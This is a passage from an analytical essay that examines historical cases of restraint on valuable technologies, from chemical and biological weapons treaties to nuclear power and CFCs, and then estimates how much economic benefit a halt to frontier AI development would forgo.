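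Opponents pointed to other economic costs. Helms expected the treaty to affect between 3,000 and 8,000 businesses, many of them too small to employ specialists in regulation. Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory described a mock inspection of a rocket-propellant plant in which samples taken outside the building revealed classified information about the propellant and how the plant made it. In 1989 Will Carpenter, one of the industry's leaders on the treaty, had accepted that a good treaty would mean "significant losses" of confidential information. Webber answered that negotiators had since fixed the problem. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

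The companies supported a ban on something they didn't sell, in a treaty that penalised countries for staying out. Their example shows that an industry may accept inspection and paperwork to protect its markets, but it is little evidence of whether an industry would give up one of its main products.

### Biological weapons and Nixon's decision

The United States gave up biological weapons before any treaty required it to. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*, an interagency report from November 1969, found that the country had run a biological weapons programme since the Second World War without a fully developed national policy. It also listed recent controversies over the testing, transport, disposal and overseas storage of these weapons, and over tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

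President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on November 25, 1969. One reason he gave was that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and he warned of global epidemics. An army can't control where a contagious disease spreads after releasing it, and the disease may infect the attacker's own people.

Nixon also had other reasons for renouncing biological weapons. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), a sympathetic account, emphasises the influence of Matthew Meselson, a Harvard scientist who had persuaded over 5,000 colleagues to sign a petition against biological warfare. The National Security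 Council largely agreed that the weapons were unnecessary.

Nixon gave up a biological weapons programme that had just succeeded after 25 years of effort, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. But the United States could still retaliate against a biological attack with nuclear weapons, or with the chemical arsenal it kept to deter others from using chemical weapons.

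The civilian loss was close to zero because the science continued. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) renamed the biological half of "Chemical and Biological Warfare" the "Biological Research Program". Over the next three years the military destroyed its biological stockpile, while scientists kept studying defences against an attack. Fort Detrick in Maryland, where much of the weapons work was done, became a centre for cancer research.

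The international treaty followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Article I, as given in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, bars members from developing, producing or keeping microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory can therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but no more than that work justifies. The article also bars equipment designed to deliver such agents as weapons. In Article X, members promise the fullest possible exchange of materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology.

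### The Soviet programme

Quantity is a weaker guide in biology than in chemistry, because microbes multiply. A vaccine factory needs a small legal stock of microbes and some fermentation tanks, and these can also produce a weapon within weeks. The treaty also created no inspection body. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

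The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme after signing the treaty, even though it was one of the three depositary governments, which look after the treaty's official documents. From the early 1970s much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose official business was civilian medicine and biotechnology. Biopreparat made some vaccines and drugs, which made the cover more convincing. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, a nominally civilian plant could produce anthrax on an industrial scale in wartime.

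In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned far more in 1989, when the director of a Biopreparat institute defected. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia later admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme had continued, which Western officials had long known, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*.

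The Biological Weapons Convention protected civilian biology without inspecting it, so a dishonest government could hide weapons work there. Inspections might have exposed some of the Soviet work, though Biopreparat's real medical production would have made the evidence hard to interpret. Governments later negotiated a verification protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would endanger biodefence and business secrets without catching cheats. American chemical companies had accepted inspections four years earlier despite similar worries about confidentiality.

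### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s, engineers in both superpowers proposed using nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals, or to break up dense rock and release natural gas, because a nuclear device releases enormous energy for its price. Non-nuclear states gave up this tool by joining the NPT, so Article V promised them the benefits of any peaceful explosions at the lowest possible charge, excluding research costs.

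The American programme, Project Plowshare, carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. The best-known excavation test, Sedan, was a 104-kiloton explosion under the Nevada desert in 1962. It left a crater about 390 metres across and 100 metres deep, and spread radioactive fallout. That year, officials shelved a plan to blast a harbour in Alaska after local Inupiat people and biologists objected.

A treaty signed in 1963 prohibited explosions that sent radioactive debris across a border, which made most canal projects legally doubtful. A presidential commission on a new sea-level canal in Central America concluded in 1970 that planners could not yet rely on nuclear excavation.

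Gas extraction came closer to commercial use. Engineers set off nuclear devices in gas-bearing rock in New Mexico in 1967 and in Colorado in 1969 and 1973. Gas flowed, but it contained radioactive material and no company sold it. Large-scale production would have required hundreds of explosions. In 1974 Colorado's voters amended the state constitution to require a referendum before anyone set off another nuclear device there. Plowshare was over by 1977. Drillers later obtained gas from similar rock by hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock with high-pressure fluid.

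The Soviet programme was larger and more useful. Between 1965 and 1988 it set off more than 120 explosions, about a third of them to map deep geological structures with seismic waves. Others created underground storage caverns or increased the flow from oil fields, and several put out fires at gas wells, including one in Uzbekistan that had burned for nearly three years. Excavation was again disappointing. A 1971 test for a canal to divert northern river water towards the Caspian Sea left a radioactive crater, and the canal was never finished. The explosions stopped as public opposition to nuclear testing grew.

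The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its negotiators included peaceful ones because a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, and setting it off gives weapon designers useful information. India had already shown the problem in 1974, when it described its first nuclear test as a peaceful explosion. During the test-ban negotiations, China asked for an exemption for peaceful explosions but settled for a clause that lets members reconsider them at a later conference, and only by consensus.

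The test-ban treaty has still not entered into force. The United States had not ratified it as of January 2024, according to FIIA, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. But when diplomats finished the text in 1996, the last American peaceful nuclear explosion had been 23 years earlier and the last Soviet one eight years earlier, so the treaty gave up little economic benefit. The benefit promised in 1968 had seemed large. Some forecasts of a technology's value fail in this way, but the NPT's negotiators could not have known that this one would.

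### Plutonium reprocessing

The United States gave up a more plausible benefit in 1977. Supporters of nuclear power had long expected to run reactors on plutonium recycled through reprocessing. They hoped eventually to build breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume and would have made the world's uranium last many times longer. India's 1974 nuclear test made American officials more nervous about this plan, because the plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

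President Gerald Ford slowed commercial reprocessing in 1976, and President Jimmy Carter deferred it indefinitely in April 1977, although investors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into a nearly complete plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. A study group sponsored by the Ford Foundation had advised that year that recycling plutonium would bring little economic gain. Ordinary reactors could run on fresh uranium, so the country could keep nuclear power while stopping a dangerous part of the fuel cycle.

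President Ronald Reagan lifted the restriction in 1981, providing a rough test of how much it had cost. Companies should have returned to reprocessing if it had been very profitable, but none did, and Barnwell never processed any used fuel. Uranium had become cheaper, utilities were cancelling reactors, and recycled fuel cost more than new fuel. The test is imperfect because investors might have feared that a later president would reverse the policy again. Still, the restriction probably saved the industry from an expensive mistake, even though it looked like a sacrifice in 1977.

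### When separation worked

The ban on nuclear explosions was the easiest to police. Explosions leave seismic signals and radioactive traces, and the NPT bans nuclear explosive devices regardless of their owner's intentions. Chemical weapons are harder to recognise. The biological treaty has the vaguest distinction between banned and permitted work, because it depends on the purpose of a laboratory that looks ordinary.

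Inspection made up for some of the vagueness in the chemical case. Dasdan rates chemical and biological weapons together as "partly separable", but the two treaties differ greatly in practice. According to the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, the OPCW has had a staff of about 500, including 120 inspectors, and an annual budget of around $101 million. That budget is very small compared with the $365 billion of chemicals that the American industry alone sold each year in the 1990s. By 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile members had declared.

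This system has limits too. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes a member's right to demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another, but no member used it in the treaty's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013, gave up the stockpile it had declared, and later used chemical weapons. Whether weapons can be separated from civilian uses depends partly on physics and chemistry, and partly on whether governments will pay for inspectors, let them in and act on what they find.

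Substitutes mattered as much as either. Armies that gave up chemical and biological weapons kept their other arms, canal builders had conventional machinery, and American power companies had fresh uranium. Carter deferred reprocessing, which can produce bomb material, and hoped that other countries would do the same. France, Britain and Japan carried on because they doubted that fresh uranium was a good enough substitute and still expected an economic benefit from getting more energy out of each tonne they imported.

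## Has a technology of great economic value ever been held back?

Governments and scientists have held back several valuable civilian technologies, some for decades. But in most of these cases, the people who decided stood to gain only a small part of the value. This matters for premise 3, that states and firms rarely bear a large economic loss for safety. Giving up weapons involved too little economic loss to test that premise, and it turned out that giving up peaceful nuclear explosions did too.

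AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has collected cases with more at stake. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger published three studies in March 2023, on geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of the harm it would do to other people. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing, then answered a standard list of questions about each of the promising ones.

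### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the planet's environment to counteract climate change. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) examines one version, which would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, so that slightly less sunlight reaches the ground. The report estimates the direct cost at $1-10 billion a year and the benefit, mostly avoided climate damage, at roughly $1-10 trillion a year by mid-century. Lower solar power output and possibly poorer crop growth might cost up to another $100 billion a year.

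No country has tried solar geoengineering, and Heninger attributes this to opposition among scientists. Until 2006, an informal taboo limited journals to one or two papers a year on the subject. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo that year, and by 2009 journals were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments remained rare. Most climate scientists opposed them, so government agencies seldom paid for them, and environmental groups campaigned against individual projects. Researchers had proposed two outdoor tests of stratospheric spraying since 2010, and neither went ahead. Opponents have blocked the experiments that would measure the method's risks, and governments are unwilling to use it without those measurements.

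The trillions in benefits would be spread across the whole world, however. Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year over its existing climate policies, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global figure. A coastal city could build flood defences for the same money or less. He considers the net benefit marginal for the biggest oil companies, which might want to protect their market. Most of the gain is also decades away, so a government that waits has not yet lost much.

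The estimate also depends on Heninger's view that the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of unchecked warming. Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025) disagree, warning that geoengineering could create new ecological and security threats and damage the effort to change energy systems. If they are right, governments have given up much less than Heninger thinks.

The restraint has also begun to weaken. In April 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets released balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, agreed to fund small outdoor experiments on cooling the climate.

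### Nuclear power

Countries have made opposite choices about nuclear power. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed its four reactors by 1990. A later government that wanted to return to nuclear power estimated that this decision had cost over €50 billion. But in 2011, months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94% of voters rejected the government's plan.

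The United States never banned nuclear reactors, but it did make them slower and more expensive to build. Heninger's study of nuclear power, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Between 1978 and 2013, no American company started building a reactor that it later finished. With so few plants under construction, engineers also had little chance to learn how to build them more cheaply.

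To estimate the loss, Heninger supposes that a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, came from new reactors instead of coal. He assumes that under different regulation nuclear power would have cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. That would save $16 billion a year, in a market with annual sales of about $400 billion. Avoiding climate damage would save about another $30 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent some 20,000 early deaths. The direct saving is close to zero when nuclear power is compared with natural gas, which American utilities mostly used to replace the coal plants they closed.

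The $20 figure is the weak point, because Heninger gets it partly by assuming that Americans could have built reactors as cheaply as South Koreans, at a quarter of the American cost. At actual American prices, new reactors were a bad investment. Pendleton, Levite and Dalton, in *New Nuclear Responsibility*, attribute the industry's repeated disappointments to delays and cost overruns as well as to concerns about safety and waste. Stricter rules caused some of those overruns, but nobody knows how many. By the late 1970s reactors were no longer profitable, partly because a regulator had made them so expensive, so American utilities were not turning down easy profits for the sake of safety.

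Germany is a better test, because its reactors already existed and most of the cost of nuclear power is in construction. After Fukushima, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government decided to close them all. Heninger cites an estimate that shutting half of them added $1.6 billion a year to the cost of generating electricity and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit of avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents was $0.2 billion a year. Germany still closed the last reactors in April 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy scarce. It also agreed to pay the owners about €2.4 billion in compensation.

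Germany, a rich democracy, gave up a working, profitable technology because voters thought it unsafe. The loss was bearable, at less than 0.1% of the German economy each year.

Attitudes to nuclear power have since shifted. Belgium repealed its own phase-out law in 2025. In the United States, technology companies want more electricity for AI, and the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a critical account, describes policies that would reduce regulatory oversight to speed up reactor construction. Nuclear power would have given millions of people slightly cheaper electricity and cleaner air, but few of them would lobby for such a small gain. A company that can't open a data centre without a new power station has a much stronger reason to lobby.

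### Vaccine trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. In an ordinary trial, researchers have to wait for some of the thousands of participants to catch the disease in daily life. During the covid pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in challenge trials. Researchers in Britain began infecting volunteers in March 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

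AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that a faster start could have brought the COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months. The pandemic cost the United States $10-22 trillion over 25 months, so two months account for $0.8-1.8 trillion and about 100,000 deaths. A second method, which compares death rates before and after vaccination began, gives only 20,000 deaths. The paper multiplies the American cost by four and the deaths by six to get a rough global total.

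His timetable optimistically assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, but the same study puts the minimum preparation time at eight months and the typical time at 12 to 18 months. Scientists identified the virus in January 2020, so eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have ended in November, when Pfizer and Moderna announced that their ordinary trials had succeeded. On that schedule, a challenge trial would have saved nothing unless researchers had skipped steps that protect volunteers or had prepared for such trials before the pandemic.

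Ethics committees have slowed challenge trials but not stopped them. The trials are legal, and researchers have used them for malaria, influenza, cholera and many other diseases. About 30 begin each year, roughly 2% of all infectious disease trials, according to PharmaVoice, a trade publication.

The most useful part of the study may be its account of how those committees work. Congress created institutional review boards in 1974, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. If a volunteer dies in a trial, the board that approved it can expect public anger. If the trial succeeds, the researchers get the credit, and hardly anyone blames a board for deaths that a faster trial would have prevented. Board members therefore have good reason to be cautious, however much a trial would benefit everyone else.

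*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, an AI Impacts overview by one of Heninger's colleagues, makes the same observation about regulators in general and suggests that similar boards might be worth considering for AI. These boards would need to be independent of anyone who profits from AI, and a government that sees AI as a source of growth may not want to create them.

### Who would have received the money?

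The overview also raises the project's most serious doubt about its own cases. It puts the total value at stake at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars but says the temptation facing any particular actor might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been better public health, which utilities can't charge for. The vaccine companies might have gained less than it seems from launching earlier, because demand would still have been there two months later. Heninger's own study estimates more confidently that an earlier launch would have brought Pfizer or Moderna billions of dollars in extra profit.

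A technology worth trillions to the world can be worth very little to the person who turns it down. AI companies already earn large revenues from their product, and according to the overview, they will probably capture its value more easily than companies that build reactors or spray particles could. If so, resisting AI would be harder than resisting any of the three technologies Heninger studied, even if the total benefit were the same.

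### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers profited from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, blew insulating foam and cleaned electronic circuits. CFCs also drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, the gas that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end it altogether. Rich countries stopped making CFCs by 1996, except for a few essential uses, and developing countries had until 2010.

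The companies lost less than this suggests, because they could sell substitutes. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only around 2% of its revenue. It resisted regulation for years before supporting international limits in 1986. Replacements were not ready for many uses when governments signed the treaty, and a firm deadline gave chemical companies a reason to develop them. The new chemicals were harder to make and more expensive, which suited large companies with good laboratories.

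Governments could also tighten the Montreal Protocol as they learned more. The current text of *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) has separate articles for hydrochlorofluorocarbons, an early replacement for CFCs that still damages ozone somewhat, and hydrofluorocarbons, a later replacement that does not damage ozone but warms the climate.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules discouraged countries from staying out. UNEP's original *Article 4* gave members one year from the treaty's start to ban imports of CFCs from non-members. It also required them to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, so that they could ban those too. The amended version from UNEP extends the import ban to groups of chemicals that members added to the treaty later. Without these rules, a country could have stayed out and taken over the business that members were giving up. The bans meant that each new member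 shrank the market an outsider could sell to.

Poorer countries also received money. China and India expected hundreds of millions of their citizens to buy a first refrigerator, and neither wanted those refrigerators to cost more because of a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of converting factories in developing countries to permitted chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, plus another $80 million if China and India joined, which both had done by 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, which is large for a side payment but small compared with the revenues of a major industry.

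The United States expected to gain from the Montreal Protocol's controls on CFCs. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls would cost the country about $21 billion over several decades and bring more than $3 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the treaty. There has been cheating, but it can be detected because CFCs leave traces in the air. After 2012, scientists detected new emissions of one banned CFC and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

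Governments ended the profitable CFC business worldwide, and companies went along with it. The only economic benefit lost was the difference in value between CFCs and the next best chemical.

### Mining in Antarctica

The countries that jointly govern Antarctica banned all mining there in the Madrid Protocol of 1991, exempting only scientific research. Three years earlier, they had negotiated an agreement that would have allowed supervised mining. Australia and France refused to sign that agreement in 1989, the year a supply ship spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula and the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska.

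When countries banned mining in Antarctica, nobody knew how much its minerals were worth. Geologists had found coal and iron ore and suspected there was oil under the surrounding seas, but no company had found a deposit worth extracting from under thick ice or among icebergs. Mining companies could also get the same minerals elsewhere. With so little immediate profit at stake, there was no industry to fight the ban.

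The negotiators allowed for the possibility that this would change. Until 2048 the countries with voting rights can lift the ban only by unanimous agreement. After that, any of them can call a review conference. If the conference votes to change the ban and the change has not taken effect within three years, a member can withdraw. Russian ships have continued to survey the seabed around Antarctica, and Russia describes these surveys as science. The ban has lasted more than 30 years, but no one has yet discovered a profitable oilfield that would test it.

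### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

The best-known failure to hold back a valuable technology concerns the machines of the Industrial Revolution. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, and whether regulation could prevent this. They find few precedents, because hardly any technology has had an effect on that scale. The closest they suggest are Neolithic farming methods and the machines that began modern industry, including the steam engine and the spinning jenny, which spun many threads at once.

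Britain prohibited the export of textile machinery and other equipment through a series of laws, some dating back to the 1690s, and also barred skilled workers from emigrating. People still smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers from the 1780s to the 1840s. One of the workers, Samuel Slater, left for America in 1789 and helped found its cotton industry.

*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) concludes from government records that Britain's restrictions on machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. In 1824 Parliament allowed skilled workers to leave but kept many of the restrictions on machines, although those workers knew how to build them. It gave up the remaining restrictions in 1843. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's notes on Jeremy's article, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machinery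 at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. According to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, many British industrialists also opposed the ban because it limited their market.

Erdil and Besiroglu take this as a warning about any technology that promises large economic gains. They expect controls on AI to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They expect those controls to work less well than the regulation of nuclear energy, because AI offers far more economic value than reactors and perhaps an overwhelming military advantage. They think regulation might delay very fast growth but is unlikely to prevent it.

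The ban is a poor test of premise 3, however. Britain wanted to keep using textile machinery while preventing foreigners from competing, and it had no safety reason to renounce the machines. Foreign manufacturers had never agreed to the ban, and they could gain a great deal by breaking it and nothing by respecting it. Its failure is better evidence of what happens when one country tries to withhold a valuable technology from its rivals. Even that comparison is limited, because a spinning jenny was far simpler to copy than an advanced computer chip, and customs officers had few means of finding smuggled machines.

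Erdil and Besiroglu have since co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they now have a financial interest in the question. The company's essay "The future of AI is already written" claims that full automation is inevitable. Drago's *Technocalvinism* criticises that claim and argues that societies can still choose to develop some technologies before others.

### Does AI pay back too quickly?

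Heninger draws a more hopeful lesson from his cases. He thinks that ordinary institutions could hold back AI without any worldwide system of surveillance, as they did nuclear power in the United States. Regulation made that industry unprofitable, and its share of electricity stayed at about 20% while the rest of the economy kept growing. In 1978, officials had recently forecast that nuclear power would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. Heninger suggests that someone told then that the United States would complete no newly started reactor until 2023 might have guessed that a war, an economic collapse or a police state was coming.

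He also doubts that forbidden research simply moves abroad. Innovation tends to cluster in a few places that have capital, skilled people and reliable laws, and those clusters are hard to rebuild elsewhere. During the pandemic Russia and China approved vaccines earlier than Western countries did, but he thinks their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research stayed in the West. He accepts that AI differs in some ways. People can do AI research remotely and copy the finished system as software, and in simple economic models whoever adopts powerful AI gains a great deal. He also limits his claim to pauses of about 50 to 100 years, since most of his examples have lasted around 50.

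Some readers replied that AI pays back much faster than a reactor. A utility may wait ten years or more for a plant to open and decades to recover its money. A company can train and sell an AI system within a year, and perhaps break even a few years later. Politicians who restrict AI would therefore see the cost while still in office. Heninger answered in 2023 that most governments expected AI to add perhaps one percentage point to annual growth, a benefit similar in size to some that countries had already refused.

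The objection has become stronger since then. When American regulators tightened the rules for reactors, most of the plants they prevented were still at the planning stage. AI companies already have customers, investors and employees who would notice a restriction immediately. *Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists features that helped past restraint succeed, including a long, uncertain path to any payoff and no profitable uses along the way. Maas considers these features weaker or absent in AI.

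Germany's nuclear reactors are the obvious exception, since they had owners and customers too. But Germany could buy electricity from other sources, and it closed the reactors over 12 years.

### Comparing the cases

The table puts the cases side by side. The values are not strictly comparable, because some are annual flows and others are one-off losses.

| Case | Value at stake | Who would have captured it | Substitute | Reach of the restraint | Duration |
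|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1-10 trillion a year by mid-century; about $10 billion for one large country | Mostly the world at large | Cutting emissions, at greater cost | Nearly global, without a treaty | Since the 1970s, now weakening |
| New reactors in the US | $16 billion a year against coal, almost nothing against gas, plus health and climate benefits | Electricity customers and the public | Coal and gas | National | About 35 years |
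| Existing reactors in Germany | For half the reactors, $1.6 billion a year plus climate and health costs | Owners, customers and the public | Coal, gas, renewables and imports | National | Since 2011, complete in 2023 |
| Covid challenge trials | Trillions of dollars on an optimistic timetable, perhaps nothing on a slower one | Mostly the public, partly drug companies | Ordinary trials | Separate national decisions | About a year |
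| CFCs | Around 2% of the largest producer's revenue | Chemical companies | New chemicals from the same companies | Global, by treaty | Since 1987 |
| Antarctic minerals | Unknown | Mining companies and governments | Mines elsewhere | Global in practice, by treaty | Since 1991 |
| British textile machinery | A large part of early industrial growth | Foreign manufacturers | Older, slower methods | One country against the rest | Several decades, with constant smuggling |

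The successes show that people sometimes give up a valuable technology, but premise 3 is only that they rarely do. Testing that premise would require a list of all technologies that were both profitable and dangerous, restrained or not. AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint and found some, but those cases don't show how many technologies went ahead despite similar worries. One reader of Heninger's argument made this objection and noted that bans tend to fail when people can break them cheaply and in secret. The textile ban doesn't show how rare restraint is either, because Erdil and Besiroglu chose it as an example of failure.

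Maas thinks people usually underestimate how often technologies have been held back. People remember the weapons that governments built but pay little attention to abandoned projects, and historians may assume that an unbuilt technology would never have worked. English investors, for example, neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Sawmills count as a technology that people held back, but the investors weren't knowingly giving up a fortune for the sake of safety.

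Among these seven cases, restraint was easiest where a good substitute existed or where the benefit was spread over so many people that no one fought for it. Germany came closest to deliberately sacrificing something valuable, and it acted alone. Its decision removed the risk of an accident in its own reactors, even though France kept dozens running next door. But a single uncontrollable AI system might endanger every country, so restraint would have to be almost worldwide. Only the two treaties and the informal resistance to geoengineering have come close to that, and none of them required a government or company to give up a large and immediate profit.

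## How large is the economic benefit at stake in advanced AI?

Most of the largest estimates of AI's economic benefit are for systems that nobody has built yet. This matters for premise 2, that stopping frontier AI would have a large opportunity cost, because a halt would not take away all the gains from AI. *Current gains* already come from today's systems. *Adoption gains* would come from using those same systems more widely. *Capability gains* could come only from more capable systems.

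If governments stopped developers from training more capable systems but left existing ones on sale, the world would keep its current gains and could still gain from wider adoption. It would mainly lose the gains from more capable systems, which are the hardest to estimate.

### What today's systems yield

The revenue of the largest AI developers has grown very quickly, although the latest figures are unaudited. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was over $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*), and has since neared $70 billion, according to unnamed people (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Anthropic's has passed $65 billion, according to an unnamed source (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Companies usually calculate these figures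 by multiplying a recent month's sales by twelve, so a fast-growing company will have earned much less over the past year.

The two latest figures total about $135 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output. Revenue is only a rough guide to benefit, because it leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay, and some of it just covers the cost of chips and electricity.

Investors are betting on a far larger benefit. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% in a year (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). This spending is a cost, and not all of it is for AI. It reflects what the companies expect to earn, and they could be wrong.

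Most firms still don't use AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that 18% of American firms used it in late 2025, or 32% if larger employers count for more. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found faster adoption among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% of which were expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

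AI can speed up coding much more than it increases the output of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and find customers, so faster coding alone may not produce much more useful software.

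### Wider use or better systems?

The model that Korinek and colleagues built can separate adoption gains from capability gains. It treats the economy as a large collection of tasks. AI can perform some of them, people use it for a fraction of those, and each use raises productivity by a certain amount. Leaving aside new ideas, the overall effect is approximately:

**productivity gain = labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those done with AI × gain per task.**

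Labour's share is 60%. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI can affect 14% of tasks and that people use it for 10% of those, or about 1.4% of the economy's work. The table applies the formula to their numbers. The last row uses their most extreme scenario for 2030. The middle row combines today's capabilities with that scenario's adoption rate, a case they do not model.

| Case | Tasks AI can affect | Share of those done with AI | Gain per task (natural log) | Productivity gain |
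|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current use | 14% | 10% | 0.30, or 35% more output | 0.25% |
| Today's systems, used widely | 14% | 60% | 0.30, or 35% more output | 1.5% |
| More capable systems, used widely | 50% | 60% | 0.80, or 123% more output | 14% |

In the extreme scenario, about nine-tenths of the gain depends on more capable systems and would be lost in a halt. In the modest scenario, AI can affect 20% of tasks by 2030 and people use it for 20% of those. The productivity gain is then only about 0.7%, and most of it would survive a halt. The opportunity cost of a halt at the frontier is therefore large only if AI would otherwise have improved a great deal.

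The 14% figure is probably too low, because Korinek and colleagues count assistive uses at half weight, ignore tasks for which few people use AI, and rely on data from late 2025. If existing systems could affect 30% of tasks, using them widely would raise productivity by about 3%, twice the figure in the table. Some of the gain that appears to require more capable AI would then be available from wider use of existing systems, even after a halt.

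GDP rises more than productivity in the full model because firms respond by investing in more capital. By 2030, GDP is 1.6% higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the "substantial" scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one. The economists attach no probabilities to these scenarios, and Anthropic, whose institute published them, would profit from the larger ones. The model also leaves out advances in robotics and some ways AI could speed up its own improvement, so it could underestimate the gains from very capable systems.

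### Why growth forecasts differ so much

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026). By 2035, the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts approaches a quadrillion dollars.

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who also starts from tasks. He multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI is likely to affect within a decade by the average saving on that work. The total is small if AI affects few tasks and saves a moderate amount on each. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) bases a scenario on his work in which AI raises world growth from 2.07% to 2.19% a year. After ten years, the world would be about 1.2% richer than without AI.

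Researchers can check each number in such a calculation against data, which is its main strength. But the result depends heavily on which tasks the economist includes. A calculation based on what AI can do now or soon mostly measures current and adoption gains, so it can estimate those accurately and still leave out the value of much more capable systems.

Erdil and Besiroglu assume instead that AI can replace human workers in most or all tasks. They ask whether this would cause *explosive growth*, which they define as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in a single year. They mainly argue that an economy can invest in more machines but can't quickly produce more people. If AI systems could do people's work, the economy could invest its output in more AI workers and researchers, who would then produce more output and more ideas.

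In this model, growth keeps accelerating if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. β measures how strongly output responds to more machines, including AI workers, and λ/φ measures how strongly technology responds to more research. Ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which reduces λ/φ. One estimate from American data is that λ/φ is about 0.32, so β only has to exceed 0.68. If doubling every machine and AI worker doubled output, β would be 1, well above that threshold.

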